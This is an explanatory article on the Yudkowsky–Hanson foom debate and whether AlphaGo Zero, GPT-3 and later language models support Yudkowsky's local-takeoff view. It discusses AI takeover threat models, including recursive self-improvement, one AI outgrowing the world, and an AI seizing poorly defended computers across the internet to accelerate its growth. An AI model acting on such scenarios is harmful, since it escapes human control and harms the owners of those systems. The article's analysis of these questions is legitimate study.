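# The claim by Yudkowsky and his allies that deep learning proved Robin Hanson wrong about foom

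## What did Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about?

In the foom debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how advanced artificial intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks. Hanson expected the gains to spread through the whole economy, as the gains from industry had. They argued between 2008 and 2013, mostly before deep learning (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data) became the dominant approach in the field. Yudkowsky has since claimed that deep learning supports his side.

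Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. The two had co-founded the blog Overcoming Bias, where they debated in long posts in November and December 2008. In June 2011 they met for a ninety-minute debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. MIRI collected the posts, a transcript of the debate and some later writing in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of more than 700 pages. The forum LessWrong recommends it to most newcomers. Quotations are best checked against the book, since later retellings do not always match it.

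The Jane Street audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it (pp. 492–493 of the book). Both men lost supporters to the undecided, and Hanson said that contrarians usually "win" such votes anyway.

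According to Hanson, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that making it "friendly" was worth working on (pp. 25–26). Their largest disagreement was over how likely it was that one hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10% (p. 26). Hanson's guess doesn't imply that Yudkowsky thought foom was the most likely outcome.

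### Foom and recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky said on 1 December 2008 that he expected a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in AI development. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and "foom" to mean an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around" that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades (p. 235).

Yudkowsky expected foom to come mainly from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at making further improvements. His illustration starts with an AI that can write programs (pp. 239–240). Someone asks it for a chess program, which is an ordinary programming task. Then someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is also a programming task, but the AI itself runs on such an algorithm, so it can install the better version and start its next task with a better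 mind. Humans have invented farming and science, but they have never rewritten their own neural circuitry, and Yudkowsky thought this difference was large enough to make past growth a poor guide to the future.

Yudkowsky used bonds to illustrate how feeding output back into input changes the shape of a growth curve (pp. 244–246). If an owner spends the interest each year, the total collected grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). He did not think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such an equation, but he expected a mind redesigning itself either to fizzle or to explode (p. 249). Eurisko, a 1980s program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had fizzled after improving some of its own rules of thumb (p. 248). Steady progress at a pace humans could follow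 would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

Hanson found this unpersuasive. He answered that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually plain exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can build a model that predicts explosive growth, he argued, by picking two factors and leaving out everything that slows them (pp. 354–355). He added that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would together make it about a million times more effective, which he called nowhere near enough to overtake the world (p. 355).

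The timescale was more flexible than the definition suggests. Ten days after writing "weeks or hours", Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years (p. 403). Hanson replied that two years might give the world time to notice the AI and destroy it (p. 408).

### One project or the whole economy

At Jane Street, Hanson said the key issue was how local the change would be at the start, not how fast it would happen (p. 471). He could imagine an economy with machine intelligence growing very fast, but he doubted that a small team's AI would outgrow everyone else, a scenario for which Yudkowsky had adopted the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" (p. 436).

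Hanson argued from three earlier jumps in the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry (pp. 439–440). Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking territory and half by neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. With each jump, copying the leaders became easier, so the leaders kept a smaller share of the gains. Yudkowsky thought the better precedents were the first self-copying molecule and the first human minds, each of which broke the previous pattern altogether (p. 366). Much of the debate depends on which precedents apply, and no fact available in 2008 could settle that.

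Whether growth stays local depends partly on whether AI systems can share what they learn. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard (pp. 278–280). In 2008, nobody building an AI could buy ready-made learned knowledge and plug it in. He argued that even two AIs running identical code would form different concepts when they first saw an apple, and would then hold their thoughts in different languages. Trading improvements in code would face the same barrier, so if AI projects kept using incompatible designs, each project's improvements would stay within that project (p. 281). He allowed an exception for AIs deliberately built to trade with their own kind (p. 279).

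Hanson answered that young technologies always start with many different designs and then converge, as cars did after the steam-powered ones (p. 339). He said that academic visionaries pursue incompatible approaches, while commercial software firms try hard to match standards. He also argued that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough standards to pool their improvements (p. 341).

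Yudkowsky thought that even if Hanson was right about locality, and the AIs traded freely and grew together, humanity could lose out to a whole population of AIs as easily as to one. Human brains would still run at their old speed, with no way to install the AIs' upgrades (pp. 281–282). Hanson thought the AIs would leave humans alone, because attacking humans would threaten the legal institutions that kept the peace among the AIs themselves (p. 357).

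### Architecture or content

Hanson suspected that the whole dispute was about how powerful architecture is (p. 355). He used "architecture" to mean a system's general design, its most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean the many small modular parts that accumulate inside it. He said content included facts, such as the capital of France, and also anything within the design that helps a mind direct its attention well (p. 342).

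Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and architecture was mostly deep insights (p. 406). He thought a well-designed mind could pick up knowledge quickly by itself, with a small group of programmers as teachers and later a large pool of electronic data (pp. 402–403). Hanson compared a mind to New York, which works well because people got thousands of details right over time. A desert city with a better street plan would not draw the crowds away (p. 446). He called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy" (p. 341). He thought an AI would need some way to inherit large chunks of what humans had already accumulated (p. 342).

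Yudkowsky and Hanson also differed on how many insights were needed. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers still needed "about ten" insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality to understand intelligence (p. 445). A few minutes later, when Hanson said that a basement AI would need a whole series of architectural advantages to overtake the world, Yudkowsky replied "one or two" (p. 450). The two estimates differ because they concern different questions. Hanson held that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users (p. 10), and that powerful architectural insights are quite rare (p. 496).

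The two also differed over generality, the ability of one system to do well in many domains, although the evidence for this is more limited than it may appear. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to replace a human in biology research would need a whole mind that could learn many other jobs too (p. 277). The opposing picture, of many AIs each competent only in its own specialty, appears in the book as Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson, which Yudkowsky warned might be a misrepresentation (pp. 275–276). Hanson replied three days later to the part about trading knowledge but did not address the part about specialists (pp. 339–341).

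### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for the importance of architecture was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines split about five million years ago, too recently, he thought, for evolution to have built major new brain machinery (p. 448). Their brains have nearly the same areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science and next to nothing to the economy. He argued that a small change in design had made an enormous difference in ability, and that an AI project might cross a similar threshold with a few last changes.

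Yudkowsky also argued from brain size. The human brain is about three times larger than one would expect in a primate of human build, not a hundred times (p. 244). He concluded that even blind evolution had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and he saw no reason why a clever designer would hit them at that point. In 2008 he hedged all this, writing that the record only "lightly" suggested a threshold (p. 259) and that it might not apply to AIs that programmers build (p. 260). By 2011 he spoke of "really strong information", while admitting that he was reasoning from one sample (p. 448).

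Hanson answered that humans had gained the ability to accumulate culture. Language let people pass on insights to one another, while other animals had to wait for their genes to change (p. 455). Culture brings little benefit until it has enough support, and then the benefits compound, so a modest difference between two species could lead to total dominance without any great architectural advantage (p. 495). Chimpanzees could not copy this ability, and useful genes do not cross species boundaries (p. 128), but rival AI teams can copy each other.

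He added that chimpanzees are missing from the workplace mainly because they resist domestication (pp. 449, 463). This is the weaker part of the reply, because while it might explain why chimpanzees don't do simple work like sweeping floors, it does less to explain why Kanzi, the ape Yudkowsky brought up, never came near doing science despite absorbing unusual skills from humans (p. 455). When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson pointed to laboratory jobs that require little intelligence (p. 464).

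Hanson granted that something had happened to humans and that it might have been architectural, but he asked how many more such changes remained (pp. 449–450, 455). One past jump does not show that many more lie ahead. Yudkowsky replied mostly that the next one might be enough.

### Cyc, hardware and emulated brains

After Eurisko, Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one statement at a time. He had concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this conclusion reasonable and admired the "truly spectacular" scope of what Cyc had collected (p. 226). Yudkowsky called nearly all of it fake knowledge (p. 228). He argued that replacing every English name in Cyc with a random label would make it obvious that the program understood almost nothing about the world. He said he would not have feared Cyc even if the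 project had had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon (p. 229).

Summaries tend to make Hanson sound keener on Cyc than he was. In the same post, he wrote that Cyc gives little cause for optimism about human-level AI soon (p. 227). In 2011 he acknowledged that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format (p. 497).

On algorithms and hardware, Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. He called this a rough guess with no real numbers behind it (p. 257). According to the online essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he also wrote in a technical report at the end of the book that he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms (p. 628). He still thought more hardware could speed up an AI's growth. An AI that was improving slowly might seize poorly defended computers across the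 internet and start improving rapidly (pp. 261–263).

Hanson wrote that most AI successes come when falling hardware costs let people apply old methods more vigorously (p. 497). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* drops the word "most" from its quotation, which makes the claim universal. But Hanson did not think hardware was all that mattered. He thought future superintelligence would owe its abilities mainly to content and computing resources together (p. 498), and he told the Jane Street audience that raw computation was not that big an advantage in innovation generally (p. 453).

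They disagreed more mildly over what would come first. Hanson thought whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer, was two to six decades away. He considered it slightly more likely to succeed first than hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky thought the reverse (p. 26). Hanson also came closest to accepting a sudden local jump when he discussed emulation. An emulation is useless until it is correct, and then it works at once, so if computing were already cheap, the first team to succeed could make a great many copies very fast (pp. 461–462). He considered that combination relatively unlikely (p. 463).

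### Which predictions can be judged early

Yudkowsky's central forecast is that one AI project will suddenly outgrow the world. He expected the real foom to begin once an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do (p. 268). Until very advanced AI exists, neither slower progress nor impressive progress by human programmers can show whether he was right. Hanson's forecast of shared growth cannot be tested until then either, because it also describes an economy that such machines have already transformed.

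*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* separates this forecast from what it calls "incidental predictions", on which strong evidence could arrive earlier. These concern the prospects of Cyc, the ease of sharing between AI systems, the importance of hardware, and the race between AI and emulation. Some bear on foom more directly than others. Easy sharing would count fairly directly against a local takeoff. The fate of Cyc matters only for what it suggests about architecture and content, and a hand-typed database could fail for reasons specific to it.

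Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that programmers with only partial insight might build a mind that does many things well but cannot redesign itself, and then improve it smoothly to average human ability by their own efforts. He thought this possible but unlikely, and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree" (pp. 274–275). According to his analysis, the same smooth progress should not continue past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion (p. 275).

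## Did AlphaGo Zero count against Hanson?

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. During the match, Yudkowsky said for the first time that progress at Go supported his side. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none, and when DeepMind announced it in October 2017, Yudkowsky made his case again at greater length.

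### The first exchange over Go

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, a Facebook post from the middle of the match, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that everything about AlphaGo fitted the "local" model of AI progress. One company had a big insight and jumped far ahead of everyone else, even though it had published the recipe for an earlier version. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs and had used very few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. He also pointed to an earlier DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from pixels, without any adjustment for each game. As he remembered the debate, Hanson had said that AI companies would start trading modules as the technology improved. Yudkowsky wrote that it had since improved and they still weren't trading.

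Hanson accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big leap with a single product. But he said such leaps are rare, and most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains. Single innovations matter even less to a nation, because its economy combines the work of many teams. Hanson thought human-level AI would need competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, a range more like a nation's than a product's. A Go program has the range of an ordinary software product, and such products do sometimes leap ahead.

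He also said he could be persuaded by a dataset of software projects and innovations in which some class of AI programs showed both unusually large jumps and unusually broad economic uses. That is a lot to ask for, but a single Go program can't show how often large jumps occur, or whether the jumps get larger as programs become more general.

Yudkowsky had bet against AlphaGo. In a reader comment at Econlib (2017), he wrote that he lost two multi-thousand-dollar bets in 2016, one on the Lee Sedol match. He had taken the same side as the Good Judgment Project's "superforecasters", a group with strong forecasting records.

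### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how DeepMind turned this into a training method. The program plays against itself, and training then pushes the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and its forecast v towards the game's actual result z. The quantity to minimise is

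l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large values of the network's parameters θ. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

The program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed features.

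AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs (Google's specialised AI chips) to play matches, where the version that beat Lee had used 48. Yudkowsky's 2017 post opens by mentioning the four TPUs and the three days of training, and a reader could easily conclude that four chips did the training. But adjusting the network during training took 64 graphics processors and 19 other servers, and the self-play games needed more machines. At roughly 0.4 seconds a move, playing 4.9 million games in three days required running hundreds at once.

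DeepMind gave the program no advice on strategy but gave it the exact rules. The program could therefore compute the position after any sequence of moves and determine for certain who had won.

### Yudkowsky's case in October 2017

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky put most weight on AlphaGo Zero's success without human knowledge of Go. Go players had developed their tactics and standard corner sequences over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of them. He understood Hanson to be arguing that this sort of accumulated knowledge would prevent an AI from gaining ability quickly in many domains at once.

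DeepMind's own comparison supports him on Go. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human experts. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Yudkowsky's next argument was about DeepMind's lead. He took Hanson's view to imply that no laboratory should get far ahead of the rest, because each new application of AI would need many components made by other companies. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. If nobody else could build it, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

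DeepMind did rely on outside work, however. It took its search method from earlier Go programs and the "residual" design of its network from published research on image recognition. When Silver and colleagues tested designs on a fixed set of games, the residual design alone added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 means winning about three games in four. Such a large gain from a change in general design supports Yudkowsky on architecture, but the design came from public research, which supports Hanson on the value of shared improvements.

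Yudkowsky also stressed speed. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Human engineers had achieved this by improving and simplifying the design, so he concluded that something resembling foom could happen even without self-improvement. The progress was fast. On DeepMind's scale, the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in October 2015 rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. But DeepMind had also put far more engineering into Go than earlier projects had, so part of the gain reflects greater investment. Two years of progress at one board game is also much slower and narrower than foom, in which a system outgrows the world in weeks.

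Yudkowsky expected critics to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He replied that humans had the same closed system and still needed centuries. He suggested that Hanson's side might now have to say that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI could neither learn quickly on its own nor quickly absorb from people. He wanted this assumption written down so that everyone could look for evidence against it.

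Yudkowsky called this only "an element of evidence" for his position. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI, that he would not have predicted it, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He explained these misses by saying that reality had turned out more extreme than he was, on a spectrum from Hanson's view to his own. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a version of the post that ends more boldly, with the claim that AlphaGo Zero "looks nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis".

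The lost bet doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument. An event can support a theory whose author did not expect it, if the event was even less likely under the rival theory. But AlphaGo Zero would then have to have been unlikely under Hanson's theory, and Hanson denied that it was.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the issue was still whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks about as varied as the world economy. He thought that AI had often advanced quickly in narrow domains, but that average progress across all domains had been slow. He estimated that at past rates, human-level breadth might take centuries. That estimate now looks wrong, but his argument about AlphaGo Zero doesn't depend on it.

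Hanson wrote that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists better than any human, and linear regression makes better predictions than people do in many fields. Yet these tools had not brought anyone close to general AI. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected others to follow. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, where he thought the mass of detail mattered more. He said this was what he had meant in the debate when he played down architecture.

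Hanson acknowledged that someone could instead believe that once researchers have enough good tools, a few obvious combinations will do nearly every job in the economy, and the team that finds the last tool will leap ahead of everyone. He disagreed but granted that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

Several readers thought Hanson was giving AlphaGo Zero too little weight. One pointed out that DeepMind had improved its program by removing complicated details, the opposite of what Hanson's account of software would suggest. Hanson compared the announcement to a large terrorist attack. The day of an attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each quiet day is slight evidence that they aren't, and the whole record may show no trend. This is a fair warning against counting only the breakthroughs, but it doesn't address the reader's point about complexity.

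Hanson was more forthcoming about what would count against him. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson's side, said he would move towards Yudkowsky's if there were a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. AlphaGo Zero could be one data point in such a trend but could not establish it alone.

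AlphaGo Zero plays only Go, so it provides little evidence about Hanson's 2008 claim, which was about minds with human-level breadth. It does count against the view that a machine can't master a difficult field without inheriting what people know about it.

### Does AI need human knowledge?

Game-playing systems that came after AlphaGo Zero provide a better test of Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the writer 1a3orn said that two of them, DeepMind's for StarCraft II and OpenAI's for Dota 2, needed human data to start training. StarCraft II and Dota 2 are strategy video games in which players see only part of the map, which makes them more like the real world than Go is. 1a3orn was right about the StarCraft II system, but the Dota 2 system did not need human data to start.

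OpenAI (2018) reported that its Dota system started from random parameters and learned entirely from self-play, playing 180 years of games a day. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, in a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 playable characters.

Human knowledge did enter the Dota system in other ways. Programmers scripted some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. The team also used its knowledge of the game to decide what to reward during training, including kills and gathering resources as well as victory. Berner and colleagues considered these extra rewards important for success. In an earlier experiment with a one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI had based the reward only on whether the system won or lost. It learned about ten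 times more slowly and reached a semi-professional standard, below that of OpenAI's best version.

DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, depended on human players much more directly. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe first training it to imitate human replays, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. They then had it play against a league of other versions of itself, penalizing it for drifting too far from the human-like policy, and it ended above 99.8%.

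The replays helped because good StarCraft strategies are hard to find by chance. A player who wants an air force has to carry out a precise sequence over thousands of steps. A program that knows only ground combat will do worse when it first tries to build one, so random experiments lead it back to ground combat. In a simplified test, Vinyals and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 1,540 with all the uses of human data and 149 with none. The game's "very easy" built-in opponent rated 418. The test runs were shorter than the full training, so they don't show that self-play alone could never have worked.

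All three games could be simulated and had a clear winner, so the programs could play an enormous number of practice games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding. Most of the work in an economy has no exact simulator, and the most general AI systems so far have learned from people instead.

Those systems are language models, which learn by predicting text. 1a3orn noted that developers train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything humans have written, and choose the mixture with great care, including how much computer code to use. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture. 1a3orn thought this gave Hanson a slight edge on the importance of content, but only if language models turn out to matter more for future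 general AI than systems like AlphaGo Zero.

That evidence is from 2023. Since then, developers have increasingly trained models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from their successes, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from won games. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without human-written solutions to imitate. But the network had already learned from a vast amount of text, most of it written by humans. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can do without human examples late in training, which is a much weaker result than if it had started from nothing.

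Language models don't fit either man's 2008 position neatly. They support Hanson's view that AI needs to inherit the knowledge people have accumulated, but they learned it largely from raw text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

They also bear on the assumption that Yudkowsky wanted stated in writing. Developers train these models in months on text that took people centuries to produce, so a need for written human knowledge would not slow an AI project for long. Knowledge that nobody has written down, or that comes only from slow experiments, still could.

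## Did GPT-3 and its successors count against Hanson?

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, gave Yudkowsky a much broader example than Go. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, answer trivia questions, do simple arithmetic and write short programs. Users could often get it to do an unfamiliar task by showing it a few worked examples, without further training. In 2021 Yudkowsky said at least three times that AI progress had favoured his side of the debate.

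### What Yudkowsky said in 2021

Yudkowsky made his boldest statement in early September, in an online chat whose transcript appeared as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When an anonymous guest asked how likely a sudden takeoff was, he answered that, compared with the position he had argued against Hanson, reality had proved "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer". He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. He added that fast gains now seemed possible without recursive self-improvement.

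The same month, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that Hanson had expected developers to need to train AI in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. He remembered telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he also took it as some evidence against another of Yudkowsky's views, that the ability to reason is closely tied to pursuing goals, because GPT-3 could reason a little but hardly pursued any goals.

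In late 2021, Yudkowsky made a milder claim while arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate" when judged against later history. That comparison could be true even if both men had done badly.

Critics have sometimes overstated these claims. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) originally wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed a great forecasting record several times. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called this an unfair exaggeration of the quotations in the post, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

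Yudkowsky argues that GPT-3 should have surprised Hanson more than it surprised Yudkowsky himself. He says Hanson expected competence to require many parts, each built or trained separately, whereas Yudkowsky expected a general design to work across many domains. In his view, GPT-3 had a simpler design than either man expected and still worked across many domains.

### Did Hanson expect many separate parts?

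Hanson never says outright in the book that each domain needs its own AI. That claim comes from Yudkowsky's summary of his view, which Hanson never confirmed or rejected. Hanson did write that some systems "can just be a mass of details" and that mastering them means mastering the details (p. 351). He also thought that insights probably follow something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope (p. 144). Both remarks suggest slow, piecemeal progress, but neither rules out a single system that learns the details of many fields at once.

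Hanson's more specific predictions about how AI would acquire knowledge have held up worse. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Zack M. Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use Cyc "should be feasible well before" AIs able to use random human writings. The opposite happened when GPT-3 learned from ordinary web pages and books, without any help from Cyc. Davis thought this also counted against Hanson's remark that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture was "pure fantasy". In 2022 Hanson's defenders could reply that GPT-3 was far below human level. That reply is much weaker now, although developers now add human feedback and practice problems to the raw data.

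Davis warned against treating such comparisons as a forecasting record. It is easy to rationalise when deciding afterwards which side was "less surprised", especially when neither predicted the event.

One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* defended Yudkowsky's account of Hanson by pointing to Cyc. The reader argued that Hanson admired the project because he thought intelligence required custom engineering for many different skills, which implied that deep learning could not work. Hanson's praise of Cyc does show that he expected hand-built knowledge to matter. But his 2011 list of recent successes included the computer scientist Peter Norvig "on massive data beating elegant theories" (p. 497). Anyone who took that example seriously would have had some reason to expect GPT-3.

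In the same discussion, Kokotajlo thought advanced AI was unlikely to be a collection of specialised modules from different subcontractors, as a fighter jet is. Christiano also favoured Yudkowsky here, writing that Yudkowsky looked "unusually good" and Hanson looked "typical" on whether AI engineering would be general or specific to each domain. If Hanson's expectation was typical, GPT-3 counts against a common opinion of the time as much as against anything distinctive in his economics. But Christiano did not think Yudkowsky had the clear upper hand in the debate as a whole.

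### Did Yudkowsky expect one general system?

1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument about car design. A word search can miss a paraphrase, and the book reprints only some of the blog comments, so Yudkowsky may still have made the argument. Without a source, though, his memory is poor evidence of what he told Hanson.

The nearest passage 1a3orn found is about replacing a human in biology research (p. 277). In it, Yudkowsky compared seeking humanlike performance in just one domain to having a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He thought a chess program could win in its own specialised way, but that work drawing on abstraction, new hypotheses and long-range planning was different.

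This supports the second premise, since Yudkowsky did expect breadth, but it contains no prediction about simplicity. 1a3orn concluded that Yudkowsky probably never predicted that simple architectures would generalise well. 1a3orn is right about the text but attributes a stronger claim to Yudkowsky than he made in the 2021 quotation. There, Yudkowsky told Ngo he had argued that *complex* architectures should generalise. He added that GPT-3 had generalised more with less complexity, and presented its simplicity as something he had failed to predict.

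A defender might argue that Yudkowsky's view implied AI would be simple, because he believed only a few deep insights separated the AI of the time from human level. 1a3orn answered that rockets also rest on a few fundamental ideas and are still very complicated. The history of language models doesn't clearly fit the "few insights" view either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, which sounds more like Hanson's view. One reader replied that the main difference was more compute, along with the engineering needed to use it.

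### How general was GPT-3?

GPT-3 was simple by the standards of the debate. It was mostly one large transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 for translation. AlphaGo, by contrast, had combined separate networks with a search procedure.

Yudkowsky himself was cautious about how general GPT-3 was. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes him as saying that it had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". Yudkowsky said it was less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but better than one at the wide range of problems that people can pose as text. He attributed this breadth to training on large and varied datasets, from which the system memorised relatively shallow patterns.

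That explanation weakens the comparison with car design. Humans can design cars even though evolution never selected anyone for it, but GPT-3's training text covered cars, cookery, law and most other subjects that users asked about. Its breadth could therefore come from a general architecture, broad content, or both, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about. Its ability to pick up tasks from a few examples is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because OpenAI had not trained it separately for each task.

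DeepMind's Gato, released in May 2022, raised the same difficulty. A single network could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. In response, David Johnston moved his forecast for general AI on the website Metaculus from 2034 to 2026. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in a single system. Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus for reacting so strongly, and Kokotajlo agreed that forecasters should have moved earlier, because DeepMind had only combined components that were already public. But DeepMind had trained Gato largely on recordings of other agents, many of them specialists in a single task. Gato showed that one network could have many skills, but gave much less evidence about whether it could learn them without specialists to copy.

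### Why Yudkowsky preferred MuZero

Yudkowsky cited GPT-3 against Hanson while doubting that it was on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In the September chat, he said that GPT-3 "doesn't scale" and that he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. MuZero learns to predict the features of a game that matter for choosing moves, then uses those predictions to search ahead.

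He did not explain what he meant by "scale". If he meant that larger training runs would stop producing better language models, he was wrong, as GPT-4 showed in 2023. But he may have meant that giving the finished GPT-3 more computing power would not make it much more capable. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, plays better when it has longer to search, whereas GPT-3 did a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text. Earlier in the chat, Yudkowsky had imagined a dangerous AI that its operators could "crank up" with more computing resources, which fits the second meaning.

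On that reading he described GPT-3 correctly, but language models soon gained the ability it lacked. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better when it spent longer reasoning before it answered. Developers still build the leading general-purpose models from language models like GPT-3, but they now also train them by trial and error, as the game-playing programs were trained.

Yudkowsky told Ngo he suspected that "Stack More Layers" alone would not produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but it did much more than add layers to build them, so their abilities don't settle whether he was right.

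### Mathematics and biology

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in remarks that preface the September transcript that "good" versions of computer programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away" from full AGI.

General-purpose models now program and do mathematics at a very high level, which would have been impossible if each skill had needed a separately built system.

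Those two fields are still much narrower than a whole economy, and Yudkowsky's view allowed for a mathematical specialist. He told Ngo that a shallow system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising many patterns from self-play. He also said there was "very very little" that his model of intelligence ruled out. AI's success at mathematics gives less support to a view that flexible, because the view would also have fit other outcomes.

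In the September chat, Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, in support of his 2008 claim that a superintelligence could solve protein folding. But AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program, and it works without the "whole mind" he thought a replacement for a human biologist would need. Predicting structures is only part of a biologist's work, so AlphaFold 2 does not refute his claim about what replacing a biologist would take.

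### Emulations and the pace of progress

The success of language models also bears on Hanson's forecasts about timing. Alexander wrote in 2022 that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which probably made Hanson's position "less relevant than in 2008". 1a3orn agreed that Yudkowsky's forecast was better here but counted it as only a small point in his favour, because both men had been very uncertain about dates.

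Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries fared worse. He had asked researchers how far their subfields had come towards human ability over about twenty years, and projected that rate forward. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, answered 5% for her field. At a steady pace, reaching human ability would take 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years.

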